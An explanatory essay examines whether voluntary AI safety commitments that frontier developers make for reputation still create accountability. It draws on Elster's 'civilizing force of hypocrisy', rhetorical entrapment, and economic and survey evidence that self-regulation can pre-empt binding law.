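# Whether AI safety commitments made for reputation still create accountability

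## What is a reputational safety commitment, and what would it mean to be held to one?

A reputational safety commitment is a public promise about safety that a company makes wholly or largely to improve how others see it, whether or not the company also means it. Firms in many industries make such promises, but they have mattered more than usual in artificial intelligence because, for several years, few laws specified how frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, should test a model for danger or when they should hold one back. The companies' own promises covered much of what the law did not. Some people think a promise made for the sake of a company's image still gives critics a standard to use against it, while others think the company has only gained time.

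### The promises

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). Another White House accord followed in September 2026.

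The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the full text of the second round in 2023, contains eight promises on safety, security and trust. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous behaviour by attacking them (red-teaming), and to guard their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They also promised to reward people who report flaws, develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on every significant new model they released. Where the promises mentioned particular models, they applied only to generative models more powerful than the best one the company already had. The companies intended the commitments as a placeholder for law, to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".

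The next large round came on 21 May 2024, at a summit that the British and South Korean governments held in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen signatories to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI), two were South Korean (Samsung Electronics and Naver) and two came from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai had signed by February 2025, MLex (2025) reported. The Seoul commitments were more demanding than the White House ones. Each company promised to publish, before the next summit in early 2025, how it would measure severe risks and the level at which it would judge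 them intolerable. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below that level, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories could change their approach as the science developed, provided they published the change and gave reasons.

Each Seoul signatory promised to write a safety framework, which is a developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for such capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve frameworks as of December 2025. In most, the company names a capability, such as helping someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and says when it will test for it. If a model has that capability,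 specified safeguards must be in place before the company releases the model or continues training it. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards on deployment, nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

The wording of these commitments varies a good deal. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the danger. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Each company can also rewrite its own commitments. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, when version 3.4 took effect.

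These documents are less voluntary than they once were. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The statute lists the topics the framework must cover and lets the company describe its own approach to them. A promise first made for reputation can therefore become legally binding, although the company still chooses much of what it promises. However, in their international review of AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most risk management in the field was still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law.

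### Motive, content and effect

Arguments about these promises often confuse three things: the motive, or why the company made the promise; the content, or what the words commit the company to; and the effect, or what happens because of the promise that would not have happened otherwise. Critics who call a commitment a public relations exercise and defenders who insist that the founders really do worry about the risks are both making claims about motive. Neither claim establishes what effect the commitment has.

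Motive is hard to establish. The 2023 documents clearly show concern for image. The commitments list "ensuring public confidence in AI" alongside national security as one reason for red-teaming, and the September fact sheet puts half of its eight promises under the heading "Earning the Public's Trust". But a company can want public confidence and still be sincere, and people within a large company can have different motives. Its researchers may want a rule because they fear the technology, and its lobbyists may want the same rule because they fear Congress.

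Suppose a company, Northmere, makes two safety promises in the same year. After a week of bad headlines, its communications department promises to publish an outside laboratory's test report within thirty days of every model release. The chief executive thinks this is pointless and hopes nobody will read the reports. The founder makes the second promise, and sincerely means it, that Northmere will always put the safety of humanity before commercial success. The following spring, with a rival about to launch, Northmere releases a model in a hurry, and thirty days pass without a report. Anyone can check the dates and show that Northmere broke the first promise, even though the company made it to protect its reputation. It is much harder to hold Northmere to the founder's promise. The founder can honestly reply that humanity is safer with a careful company in the lead, and no outsider can prove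 otherwise. A court would probably call the founder's promise puffery, meaning praise or aspiration too vague for anyone to rely on.

A company that cares only about its image, however, will usually prefer the vague sentence, which wins the same praise at less risk. If it has to be precise, it will be precise about something easy to do. A company's motive therefore helps predict what it will commit to, though it doesn't determine what others can do with the commitment afterwards. Motive also affects what the company does out of public view. If Northmere's outside laboratory tests a weaker version of the model than the one on sale, only a company that cares about the result will correct this without being asked.

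Real commitments mix precise and vague sentences. The 2023 text contains a fairly exact duty to publish reports that include the safety evaluations a company carried out, but it also says the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". There are gaps in the precise parts too. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a 2023 piece for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies had not said how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could find dangers, release the model anyway and still meet the literal terms of its red-teaming promise.

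Readers can also think a promise commits a company to more than it does. Anthropic replaced its framework with a third version in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone writing as a member of the company, conceded that some people would be upset to see it move away from hard commitments. The post said that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself. A company earns its reputation from the impression its promise gives, but critics can enforce only the text. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* judged it better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice, but worried that other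 developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Critics use the term safety-washing, modelled on greenwashing, for presenting an organisation or a product as safer than its practice warrants. The charge concerns the gap between appearance and conduct, so it does not depend on motive. A firm whose leaders sincerely believe in safeguards that do not work may have safety-washed, while a firm that rewards people for finding flaws purely for the publicity has not, provided it runs the scheme well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven experts grades nine companies, comes close to making the charge against Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. It found that their leaders' reassuring public messages diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation. That finding rests on the panel's judgement of the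 evidence, and a different panel might reach a different conclusion.

### Being held to a promise

A promise must be more than public to create accountability. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor owes an account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Many scholars of public administration now use this definition. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but the definition also applies fairly well to companies.

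Transparency alone does not meet this demanding definition, because a company can publish a great deal without any particular body examining it. An account that the actor is free to give or withhold does not meet it either. Bovens did accept that the obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, and that the consequences can be informal too, such as the damage that bad publicity does to a career. Consequences must be possible, but the forum need not impose them every time, or impose them itself. An ombudsman who exposes waste usually cannot punish anyone, but parliament can read the ombudsman's report and put pressure on the minister.

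By this test, a safety framework on a company's website supplies only a standard and perhaps some information. Whether accountability follows depends on who uses them. For AI companies, the four main forums are the press, employees, regulators and courts.

The press and the watchdog groups that supply it with findings can ask companies anything but have no power to compel them. Their sanction is exposure, which hurts a company only as far as customers, recruits and politicians care. The Future of Life Institute sent a survey to the nine companies in its index, and five answered. Not answering counted against the other four on one of the index's 37 indicators, which was the strongest penalty the institute could apply.

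Employees know more about what their company is doing than reporters do. They can raise a broken promise internally, refuse to work on a release, resign in public or report it to the authorities. Senate Bill 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers and requires the companies to maintain internal reporting channels, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

Regulators, including U.S. state attorneys general, can demand records and seek penalties if a statute covers the conduct. Under California's Senate Bill 53, only the state's attorney general can bring a case, for up to $1 million per violation, and false or misleading statements count as violations. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, but a public finding that it misled people about safety might cost it much more.

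Courts have the strongest powers. They can order a company to hand over documents, make its executives testify under oath, award damages and forbid a course of action. They are also the hardest forum to reach, because someone with a legal right at stake has to sue, and the judge will consider whether the promise was definite enough to be broken.

Legislators sometimes act as another forum by summoning and questioning executives. Unlike other forums, they can also replace a promise with a binding rule, and the dispute over reputational commitments is largely about whether promises make legislators more or less likely to do so.

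### Two arguments and three comparisons

According to the accountability argument, a public promise gives people inside and outside the company a standard to invoke, whatever the motive behind the promise. The company chose the words, so it cannot easily dismiss the standard as unreasonable or ill-informed. Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, made a version of this argument in the British government's Seoul announcement, predicting that the commitments would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

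According to the displacement argument, voluntary promises reduce the demand for binding rules by reassuring the public and lawmakers. The company then keeps the power to interpret, amend or drop its own obligations, and the public is less protected than it would have been under a law that might otherwise have passed.

Within days of the first White House announcement, Ee and O'Brien wondered whether the commitments would prove "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". Several people who welcomed the Seoul text expected a building block. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that it helped to lay the foundation for domestic regulation, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. The British technology ministry's response on the day pointed the other way. *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*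 reports that when Computer Weekly asked the ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, it replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". This press office answer does not show that ministers would otherwise have legislated, but it does show the government citing voluntary commitments in response to a question about mandatory ones.

The two arguments are compatible because they compare the promise with different alternatives. A reputational commitment is better than no promise at all if it improves conduct even a little or gives one forum one fact it can use. It is likely to do worse than a sincere promise in the same words where nobody is watching, and about equally well where somebody is. It will usually look weak next to a binding rule, which does not lapse when the company changes its mind, but that comparison is fair only if the rule was a real option.

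A promise can bind a company and still leave the public worse off. Suppose the public's protection is 0 with neither a promise nor a law, 20 with only a promise and 90 with a law. Without the promise, a law has a 50 per cent chance of passing, so expected protection is 45. If the promise reassures lawmakers and cuts that chance to 30 per cent, expected protection falls to 41 (30 per cent of 90 plus 70 per cent of 20), even though the promise has worked as the accountability argument predicts. If the promise cuts the chance only to 40 per cent, expected protection rises to 48. If it makes a law more likely by showing legislators what companies have already accepted, the public gains from both the promise and the higher chance of a law.

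## Why would a promise made for show bind the company that made it?

The worked example above gave a promise with no law behind it a value of 20. If the company made the promise only for show, it is not obvious why the value should be above zero. By the time the promise becomes inconvenient, the company has already been praised for it, and a court is unlikely to enforce it. The best-known reason to think the company may keep it anyway comes from Jon Elster's chapter "Strategic Uses of Argument" (1995), cited here in its French translation, *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (2005). Elster argued that people who have to appear principled end up acting on principle rather more than they wanted to, and called this the civilizing force of hypocrisy.

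### Why self-interested speakers appeal to principle

Elster distinguishes arguing, or offering reasons that purport to hold for everyone, from bargaining, or trading threats and promises. Most of the examples come from the Philadelphia convention of 1787, which wrote the United States constitution, and the French Constituent Assembly of 1789 to 1791. The chapter assumes that every speaker is rational and cares only about personal or group interest. Elster concedes that this is unrealistic, but it brings out the question of why such people would argue at all.

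Speakers have several reasons to present self-interest as principle. In *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007), Elster wrote that a speaker who said "We should do this because it is good for me" would persuade no one and lose influence. The 1995 chapter adds other reasons. Most assemblies include members with no stake in the matter, and an impartial reason may persuade them when someone else's profit would not. A speaker who seems ready to lose rather than compromise on a principle often wins concessions, which is why weak parties like to argue from principle. A principle also lets the losing side give way without humiliation. Public-interest language makes a private deal harder to detect, a point Elster takes from the legal scholar Jonathan Macey.

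Most of these reasons apply to an AI company talking to legislators. A senator with no connection to the industry will not oppose a bill to protect the company's profits, but might oppose it because the company already seems to be acting responsibly. Macey's point is a problem for the accountability argument, though, because it implies that principled language helps the company hide what it is doing.

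Hypocrisy also depends on some people being sincere. Self-serving appeals to the public interest are "parasitic on genuine appeals", as Elster put it in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), since nobody would gain by invoking the public interest if nobody cared about it. Elster suspects that a few sincere people can lead many others to imitate them, but admits that this is speculation. Even if an AI company's executives are cynical, they have reason to talk about safety if some of the researchers they want to hire, or some of the legislators they want to persuade, take the danger seriously.

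### Imperfection and consistency

Even hypocrites are limited in how they can justify themselves. Elster's article *Alchemies of the Mind* (1997), which preceded a book of the same name, describes two constraints. Under the imperfection constraint, people avoid justifications that are too blatantly self-serving, because being seen to offer them is damaging. Under the consistency constraint, they avoid justifications that contradict one another for the same reason. Elster argues that having to give reasons therefore changes how people behave, and not only how they explain their behavior afterwards.

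In Elster's account, speakers who want to disguise their self-interest do best to propose something that doesn't match it perfectly, so they have to give up part of what they want. If the rich call for a tax cut for all the rich and only the rich, few people will believe that they have the general good in mind, even if they argue that everyone would benefit. They do better to propose a cut that leaves out some of the rich and includes some poorer people.

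The concession can be small. In the 1920s, Yale officials wanted to admit fewer Jewish students but, after a scandal at Harvard, did not want an open quota. They adopted a geographical diversity policy, which reduced admissions from the New York area, where many Jewish applicants lived. As Elster recounts, the policy could help a Jewish applicant from Milwaukee and hurt a Protestant from Hoboken. It was milder than a quota but still did much of what the officials wanted.

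To earn credit from an informed audience, a company has to make a safety promise that it might one day prefer not to keep. The Seoul signatories made such a promise when they committed not to develop a model whose risks they could not reduce. People who understand the subject would not be impressed by a promise to stop only if a model acquired an ability that no one expects it to acquire.

Suspicion can also be unfair. Eriksen (2009), in *Explicating Social Action*, objects that Elster infers selfish motives merely because an argument suits the person who makes it. Elster had treated property and literacy tests for voting as disguised self-interest or prejudice. Eriksen replies that many property owners probably believed that property gave a voter independence, and that we would need more evidence to know. This is a fair criticism of Elster's history, but the constraint remains largely intact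 because it depends on what an audience suspects. An AI company that calls for licences only firms of its own size could obtain may be sincere, but it will still have trouble persuading people of that.

Consistency matters later, when following the principle goes against the company's interests. Long after the Philadelphia convention, James Madison explained why it had met in secret. In a passage that Elster quotes, he said that if the delegates had committed themselves publicly, they would have supposed that "consistency required them to maintain their ground". He wanted them to be free to change their minds. His worry applies to AI too. A company may keep a published safety threshold after newer research has made it outdated, because changing it would look like retreat.

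A 1964 vote in the US House of Representatives shows how strongly an audience can constrain legislators. Howard Smith, who chaired the House Rules Committee, tried to sink the Civil Rights Act by adding a ban on sex discrimination. The House leadership asked liberal Democrats to vote the amendment down. According to some of the accounts Elster draws on, many of them would have done so in private. But women's groups filled the galleries to watch how members voted, and the liberals would not oppose the amendment in front of them. The amendment and the Act both passed, making sex a protected category in American law.

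The liberal Democrats' public act was the vote itself, but a company's promise is separate from the training of its models, so the company can publish a demanding promise and then fail to carry it out. The imperfection constraint improves the wording of the promise, but only the consistency constraint can affect the company's conduct. Even that constraint, as Elster defines it, is narrower than a safety promise needs. It covers only conflicts between justifications, and a company can give consistent justifications while doing something else.

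Even consistent justification may be easier than it looks. Elster concedes that speakers who merely want to persuade neutral listeners can use principles opportunistically, because only those who want to deceive them about motives have to be consistent. Speakers also have many principles to choose from. Elster once estimated that the plausible-sounding norms available in wage bargaining ran "well into three figures", a remark repeated in the notes to *Alchemies of the Mind*. A company that has promised to stop when the danger is severe can later use the Northmere founder's excuse about keeping a careful company in the lead. Both the promise and the excuse appeal to the general good, so the switch may pass for a change of judgement.

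Some evidence also counts against Elster's view of publicity. In *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Naurin compared the arguments that business lobbyists made to the European Commission in confidence with those they made in public. If a public audience forces people to argue from principle, the confidential letters should have been more openly selfish than the public arguments, but they were not. One plausible explanation is that an official who grants a lobbyist's request has to defend the decision to others, so lobbyists need to supply a respectable reason even in a private letter.

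Naurin's result weakens the claim that publicity improves what people say, but it does less to weaken the claim that publicity makes it easier to hold them to what they said. An AI company may talk about safety as earnestly in a private meeting with a minister as it does on its website, but journalists can quote only the website.

### Being trapped by one's own words

Elster (2003) wrote in *The market and the forum* that "by speaking with the voice of reason, one is also exposing oneself to reason". For that to happen, someone has to reason back, and international relations scholars have paid more attention than Elster did to the people who take up a promise and use it.

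Frank Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001) examines why the European Union agreed to admit the former communist countries of Central and Eastern Europe even though several member states expected to lose by it. The applicants were poor and agricultural, and would compete with Spain, Portugal and Greece for subsidies, while France feared losing influence. Enlargement required unanimity, so any of these governments could have blocked it, and the applicants had little to bargain with.

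The applicants and their supporters did have the Community's own language to appeal to. The founding treaty of 1957 called on the other peoples of Europe who shared its ideal to join, and for decades Western governments had deplored the division of the continent. Supporters of enlargement quoted these statements back to the reluctant governments, which could not openly reject them without damaging their standing in a community built on them. This is rhetorical entrapment, in which a speaker has to act on a principle because denying it would damage their credibility too much. Eight countries from the region joined in 2004.

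The trap made existing members concede the principle of enlargement, but they still bargained hard over the terms. They phased in farm payments to the newcomers and could restrict the movement of the newcomers' workers for up to seven years. In *National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement* (2003), Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova also gave the less flattering explanation that enlargement served the existing members' long-term economic and geopolitical interests. Both accounts can be partly true, but if Moravcsik and Vachudova are right, the old promises mattered less than Schimmelfennig believed.

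In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink used the term "accountability politics" for campaigns that hold powerful actors to policies or principles they have already endorsed. Campaigners gather information about what the actor is doing and publicise how it differs from what the actor said. One of their examples is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. The Soviet Union wanted the agreement because it recognised Europe's post-war borders, and accepted the human rights provisions to get it. The following year, dissidents in Moscow formed a group to monitor whether the government complied with those provisions. In 1977, the Czechoslovak dissidents of Charter 77 cited commitments that their own government had signed.

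A promise can give critics a better argument long before it gives them any power. The Soviet government did not intend to be bound by its signature, and the dissidents did not need to believe that it did. They could cite the signature instead of asking the government to accept a foreign standard. Many went to prison for doing so, and the Moscow group had to disband in 1982.

Promises may also change an organisation from inside. In *CSR as aspirational talk* (2013), a theoretical article on corporate social responsibility, Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued that companies can improve by describing themselves as better than they are. Employees can work towards the ideal described and cite it when practice falls short. If critics attack every gap between talk and action, managers may learn to announce only what they have already done.

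Elster noticed something similar in individuals, who can come to believe their own misrepresentations. A note in *Alchemies of the Mind* cites research on wage negotiations suggesting that people who choose a comparison for strategic reasons may forget their motive and come to think the comparison fair.

Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert looked for such a change among banks in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (2012). They studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard that ten banks launched in 2003 for assessing the environmental and social risks of the large projects they finance. They used the stories that people in banks and campaign groups told about the standard to trace how a largely ceremonial adoption could become a commitment. Once the banks had presented themselves as responsible lenders, they found it harder to treat the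 standard as mere paperwork. Because this evidence concerns how participants understood events, it cannot establish how many harmful projects went without a loan.

Christensen and colleagues want critics to tolerate some gap between a company's words and its conduct, while accountability politics depends on critics exposing that gap. These views are easier to reconcile if the company says where it stands now and when it expects to reach the ideal. Critics can then tolerate the gap until that date passes, but without a date they have no set point at which to stop.

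### The argument in premises

Taken together, these mechanisms suggest that a promise made for show will bind a company under four conditions:

1. The promise is public, specific and lasting.
2. Someone who is willing to speak up can see a breach.
3. The audience that hears of the breach cares about it.
4. The company needs something from that audience.

If all four hold, the company stands to lose something by breaking the promise, but it might still break it. Let G be what the company gains by breaking the promise, p the chance that the breach becomes known, and L what the company loses if the breach becomes known. A company that cares only about its own interests keeps the promise when p × L is greater than G.

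Northmere promised to publish an outside laboratory's report within thirty days of each release. Suppose that publishing a bad report would cost it $40 million in sales, and that customers would cancel $60 million of contracts if they learned it had broken its promise. Anyone can check whether the report came out on time, so p, the chance of being caught, is close to 1 and Northmere publishes. Now suppose it could avoid the bad report by sending the laboratory a weaker version of the model, and that outsiders would discover this one time in four. The expected loss from cheating is $15 million, less than the $40 million a bad report would cost, so Northmere cheats.

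The gain from breaking a promise also varies. If a rival is about to launch and launching first is worth $200 million, Northmere will break its promise even though everyone will notice. A fixed reputational penalty can therefore be enough to make a company keep its promise when no rival is close to launching, but too small during a race, when people most wanted the promise to hold.

#### Public, specific and lasting

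Human rights treaties are a useful test because they meet this condition better than most corporate promises. Governments sign them publicly, the texts are long and fairly detailed, and few states withdraw. Many governments have also ratified them with no apparent intention of complying.

In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui used statistics on government repression from 1976 to 1999 to study what happened after governments ratified human rights treaties. Ratification by itself did not improve a government's conduct, and sometimes repression got worse afterwards. They concluded that many governments had ratified as window dressing. This is a case of decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a formal policy but leaves its practice unchanged. But governments behaved better where their citizens had more ties to international non-governmental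 organisations. They called this the paradox of empty promises, because the treaties did little directly but helped give human rights a legitimacy that activists could use even against insincere governments.

The first finding is strong evidence that publishing a precise promise is not enough. The second is harder to interpret, because countries whose citizens join many international organisations may differ from others in ways that also restrain their governments. The study therefore cannot show that activists succeeded because they had a treaty to cite.

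AI companies' promises are usually less specific than treaties and much easier to change. In *AI Safety Rhetoric*, an analytical note on frontier companies' public language, Kim (2026) suggests ignoring the companies' intentions and asking whether anyone could later hold them responsible. Kim thinks friendly language about consultation and shared benefits can make this harder than an openly restrictive policy would, because it spreads responsibility so widely that critics cannot find anyone to blame.

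A company that can rewrite its framework, as the Seoul commitments allow, may remove an awkward promise before it has to break it. Critics can then complain that the company withdrew a promise, which is usually a weaker complaint than that it broke one.

#### A breach that someone can see

United Nations human rights treaties rely heavily on governments' reports about themselves, and torture takes place out of sight, which may be one reason ratification alone did so little. The Helsinki monitors mattered because they collected information the Soviet government would never have supplied.

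AI companies likewise control much of the evidence about their own conduct. Outsiders can see whether a framework or a test report exists, but usually not whether a safety team had enough time to run its tests or whether an executive overruled the team. This is a serious weakness in applying Elster's mechanism to companies, since the people in the gallery in 1964 could watch the vote itself.

#### An audience that cares

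*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), by Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand, reports five studies in which participants judged people who condemned some form of bad behaviour. Participants took the condemnation as a sign that the speaker behaved well, and found it more convincing than if the speaker had simply claimed to behave well. When the speaker turned out to do what they had condemned, participants judged them more harshly than someone who had lied directly about behaving well.

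Participants did not think badly of people who condemned something but openly admitted doing it themselves, even though these people contradicted their values just as much as those who did not admit it. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not help. The researchers concluded that people dislike hypocrites much more for sending a false signal about themselves than for inconsistency alone.

By analogy, an AI company that criticises careless competitors may gain more credit than one that praises its own caution, and may lose more if it proves careless too. A company that admits it will sometimes fall short should lose less. But the participants were judging individuals in short descriptions, and had nothing to lose by disapproving. A customer who depends on a company's model might disapprove just as much and keep paying for it.

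Eriksen argues that if people follow norms only to protect their reputations, we still have to explain why anyone thinks well of those who follow them. Some people must think the norm is right. On this view, a safety promise has force because at least part of the public believes that the danger is real and that companies owe people protection from it. If that belief faded, the promise would lose its force, however clear its wording.

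#### An audience that the company needs

Disapproval matters to a company only if it comes from people who can give or withhold something. The best evidence on this condition is Beth Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), which argues that treaties work mainly through domestic politics in the countries that ratify them, by putting an issue on the government's agenda, giving people grounds to sue and helping citizens to organise. The effects were strongest in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, because people there had both a reason to act and some chance of winning. People in stable democracies had the means to demand their rights but less need of a treaty, while those in stable autocracies had good reason to demand their rights but little hope of success.

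Simmons's finding suggests looking for AI companies that fall short of their promises and depend on people who would object. A company is vulnerable if it needs scarce researchers who worry about safety, sells to banks and hospitals, or expects legislators to vote soon on its industry. A company with loyal users, secure funding and few such researchers can ignore much criticism.

Most companies have several audiences that want different things. Investors may welcome an early release that breaks a safety promise, and they may have more influence than the people who object. The loss L is then net of the approval the company gains elsewhere, so it may be small or even negative. Member states in Schimmelfennig's case were less able to offset the loss this way, because the governments quoting the old promises were partners they would have to deal with for decades.

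### The shameless and the silent

This mechanism works much better on a company that breaks its promises and shows no shame than on one that never claimed to be virtuous. Both seem to escape it, which leads to the common objection that it works only on speakers who can feel shame.

Elster's chapter assumes that speakers feel no shame and care only about their interests. They behave better because an audience can punish them for behaving badly. A shameless company that needs cautious engineers will still lose some of them when it breaks its word. It avoids consequences only if nobody it depends on objects, and in that case even a company that could feel embarrassed would suffer little more than embarrassment.

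Shamelessness does more harm if it spreads. In the public goods experiments that Elster describes, people decide how much money to put into a common pool that benefits everyone. On average, they give 40 to 60 per cent of what they have at first, but only around 10 per cent after repeated rounds. One explanation is that most people will contribute only if enough others do, so each person who stops gives others a reason to stop. Rival AI companies may treat costly safety promises in the same way. If one company openly breaks a promise and loses nothing, the others learn that their audience is forgiving and that their own restraint puts them at a disadvantage.

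A company can also drop its promise while still appearing to care about the promise's purpose. Elster describes union leaders who, instead of threatening a strike, warn that they will be unable to stop their members from striking. Managers may suspect that the leader could stop them, but they cannot be sure, because the leader knows the members better than they do. Similarly, a company can say that its rivals will go ahead whatever it does, so waiting would make nobody safer. This may be true, but outsiders often know too little about the rivals' progress to tell.

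A company that never promised anything is harder to hold to account. As Kim observes, "No one can later invoke a commitment that was never made." Experiments by Jordan and colleagues suggest that people may even be lenient towards those who openly admit their faults. Critics who attack broken promises more fiercely than refusals to promise could therefore lead companies to promise less.

Staying silent about safety has drawbacks for a company, though, for the same reasons that selfish politicians argue from principle. A company that announced it would release whatever sold best would put off some recruits and customers and give legislators a strong argument for regulating it. A vague promise will usually serve it better, and companies can still make one even in California, where large frontier developers can no longer stay silent.

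## Why might such a promise reduce the pressure for binding rules?

A promise that critics can later cite against a company may first persuade them that a law is unnecessary. The example in the first section assumed that a promise could cut the chance of a law from 50 to 30 per cent. Economists have tried to explain why this would happen, and political scientists have tested the explanation on voters, activists and officials. Most of the evidence comes from environmental policy, where companies have made voluntary promises for much longer than AI developers have.

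### Promising just enough

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) assumed that the public must spend money and effort to campaign for a law. People have to learn about the problem, organise and lobby, and they will do so only if they expect the law to be worth more to them than what they spend. Companies that foresee this can restrain themselves just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile.

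The idea comes from models of how an established firm keeps competitors out of its market, usually by making sure they would lose money. In the political version, companies deter the public from campaigning for a law by making people better off without one.

As an illustration, suppose a law on testing AI models is worth 15 to the public and costs 10 to win, for a net gain of 5. The companies then promise to test their models voluntarily, and the public believes this promise is worth 7. It therefore expects a law to add only 8, which is less than the cost of a campaign, so nobody campaigns. If the companies keep the promise, the public has 7, which is better than the 5 it would have had after paying for a campaign. If the companies deliver testing worth only 1, the public has 1 and is worse off than if they had promised nothing.

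In general, if V is the value of the law, C the cost of the campaign and r the value people place on the promise, nobody campaigns once V − r falls below C. The companies in the example could have offered a promise worth just over 5. How much they need to offer depends on the cost of campaigning as well as on the danger. If a scandal made organising easier and cut the cost of a campaign to 5, they would have to offer more than 10 and might prefer to accept the law. If a campaign cost more than 15, they would not need to offer anything.

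Pre-emption can serve the public well. People who judge a promise correctly will give up campaigning only if the promise leaves them at least as well off as campaigning would, and everyone avoids a political fight. Maxwell and colleagues also found evidence that the restraint can be real. Companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew, as measured by membership of conservation groups. But a company that restrains itself only to avoid a law has little reason to continue once the threat recedes.

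Now suppose a journalist reveals that the companies' testing is worth only 1. A law would add 14, which is more than a campaign costs, so campaigning for one is worthwhile again. If the law then passes, the promise did harm by delaying it.

Displacement therefore does the most harm where breaches are hard to see and delay is damaging. Outsiders would notice within weeks if Northmere published its test report late, but might not learn for years that it had sent the laboratory a weaker model. Delay matters much more when the damage is irreversible than when a later law can put things right. Displacement can also become permanent. The campaign is no longer worth running if the truth comes out so late that a law would add only 9, or if the groups that would have run it have dissolved and rebuilding them pushes the cost above 14.

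In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) modelled companies, activists and a regulator over time and found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. In the model, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end boycotts when no regulator is active, and activists benefit. When a regulator is active, companies do so to avoid public regulation, and activists can end up worse off.

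These models simplify the politics. Real campaigns depend on a few organisations to pay for them, even though everyone shares the benefits. A promise may therefore prevent a law by satisfying only those organisations, or only the officials who would draft it.

### Evidence from survey experiments

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used experiments to study how voters, activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programmes. They reached the activists with help from the conservation group Audubon. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The results for activists and officials are especially informative because activists have unusually strong views on the environment and officials have to decide whether to act.

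The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. If one company acts alone, a law would still add a lot because it would cover all the others. Joint pledges such as the Seoul commitments may therefore reduce demand for legislation more than a single company's safety framework does, even if the framework is more precise.

*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) reports a representative survey experiment with 1,564 people that drew on a national referendum about how Swiss companies should behave in other countries. About 60 per cent of respondents initially supported state intervention. Support fell when they considered companies' voluntary initiatives, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially.

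The two studies are compatible because a programme can be both modest and credible. Together they suggest that people respond to what they think a promise will deliver, as the economic model assumes. Improving a promise with specific wording and outside checks makes it easier to hold a company to its word, but it also makes the promise more believable, and so more likely to weaken demand for a law. The danger to the public is greatest when a promise seems specific and open to outside checks but nobody can really check it.

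In an experiment with 2,112 respondents, Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, found that accusing a company of misleading the public through greenwashing changed people's attitudes but had only a modest effect on the policies they favoured. Kolcava concluded that short-run shifts in public support for regulation were unlikely to keep companies in check. This is a problem for the idea that exposure merely ends a delay, with demand for a law recovering as soon as the truth comes out, as in the illustration. But survey respondents meet an accusation only once, and months of press coverage might affect them more. Organisations that felt deceived might also react more strongly than the average respondent.

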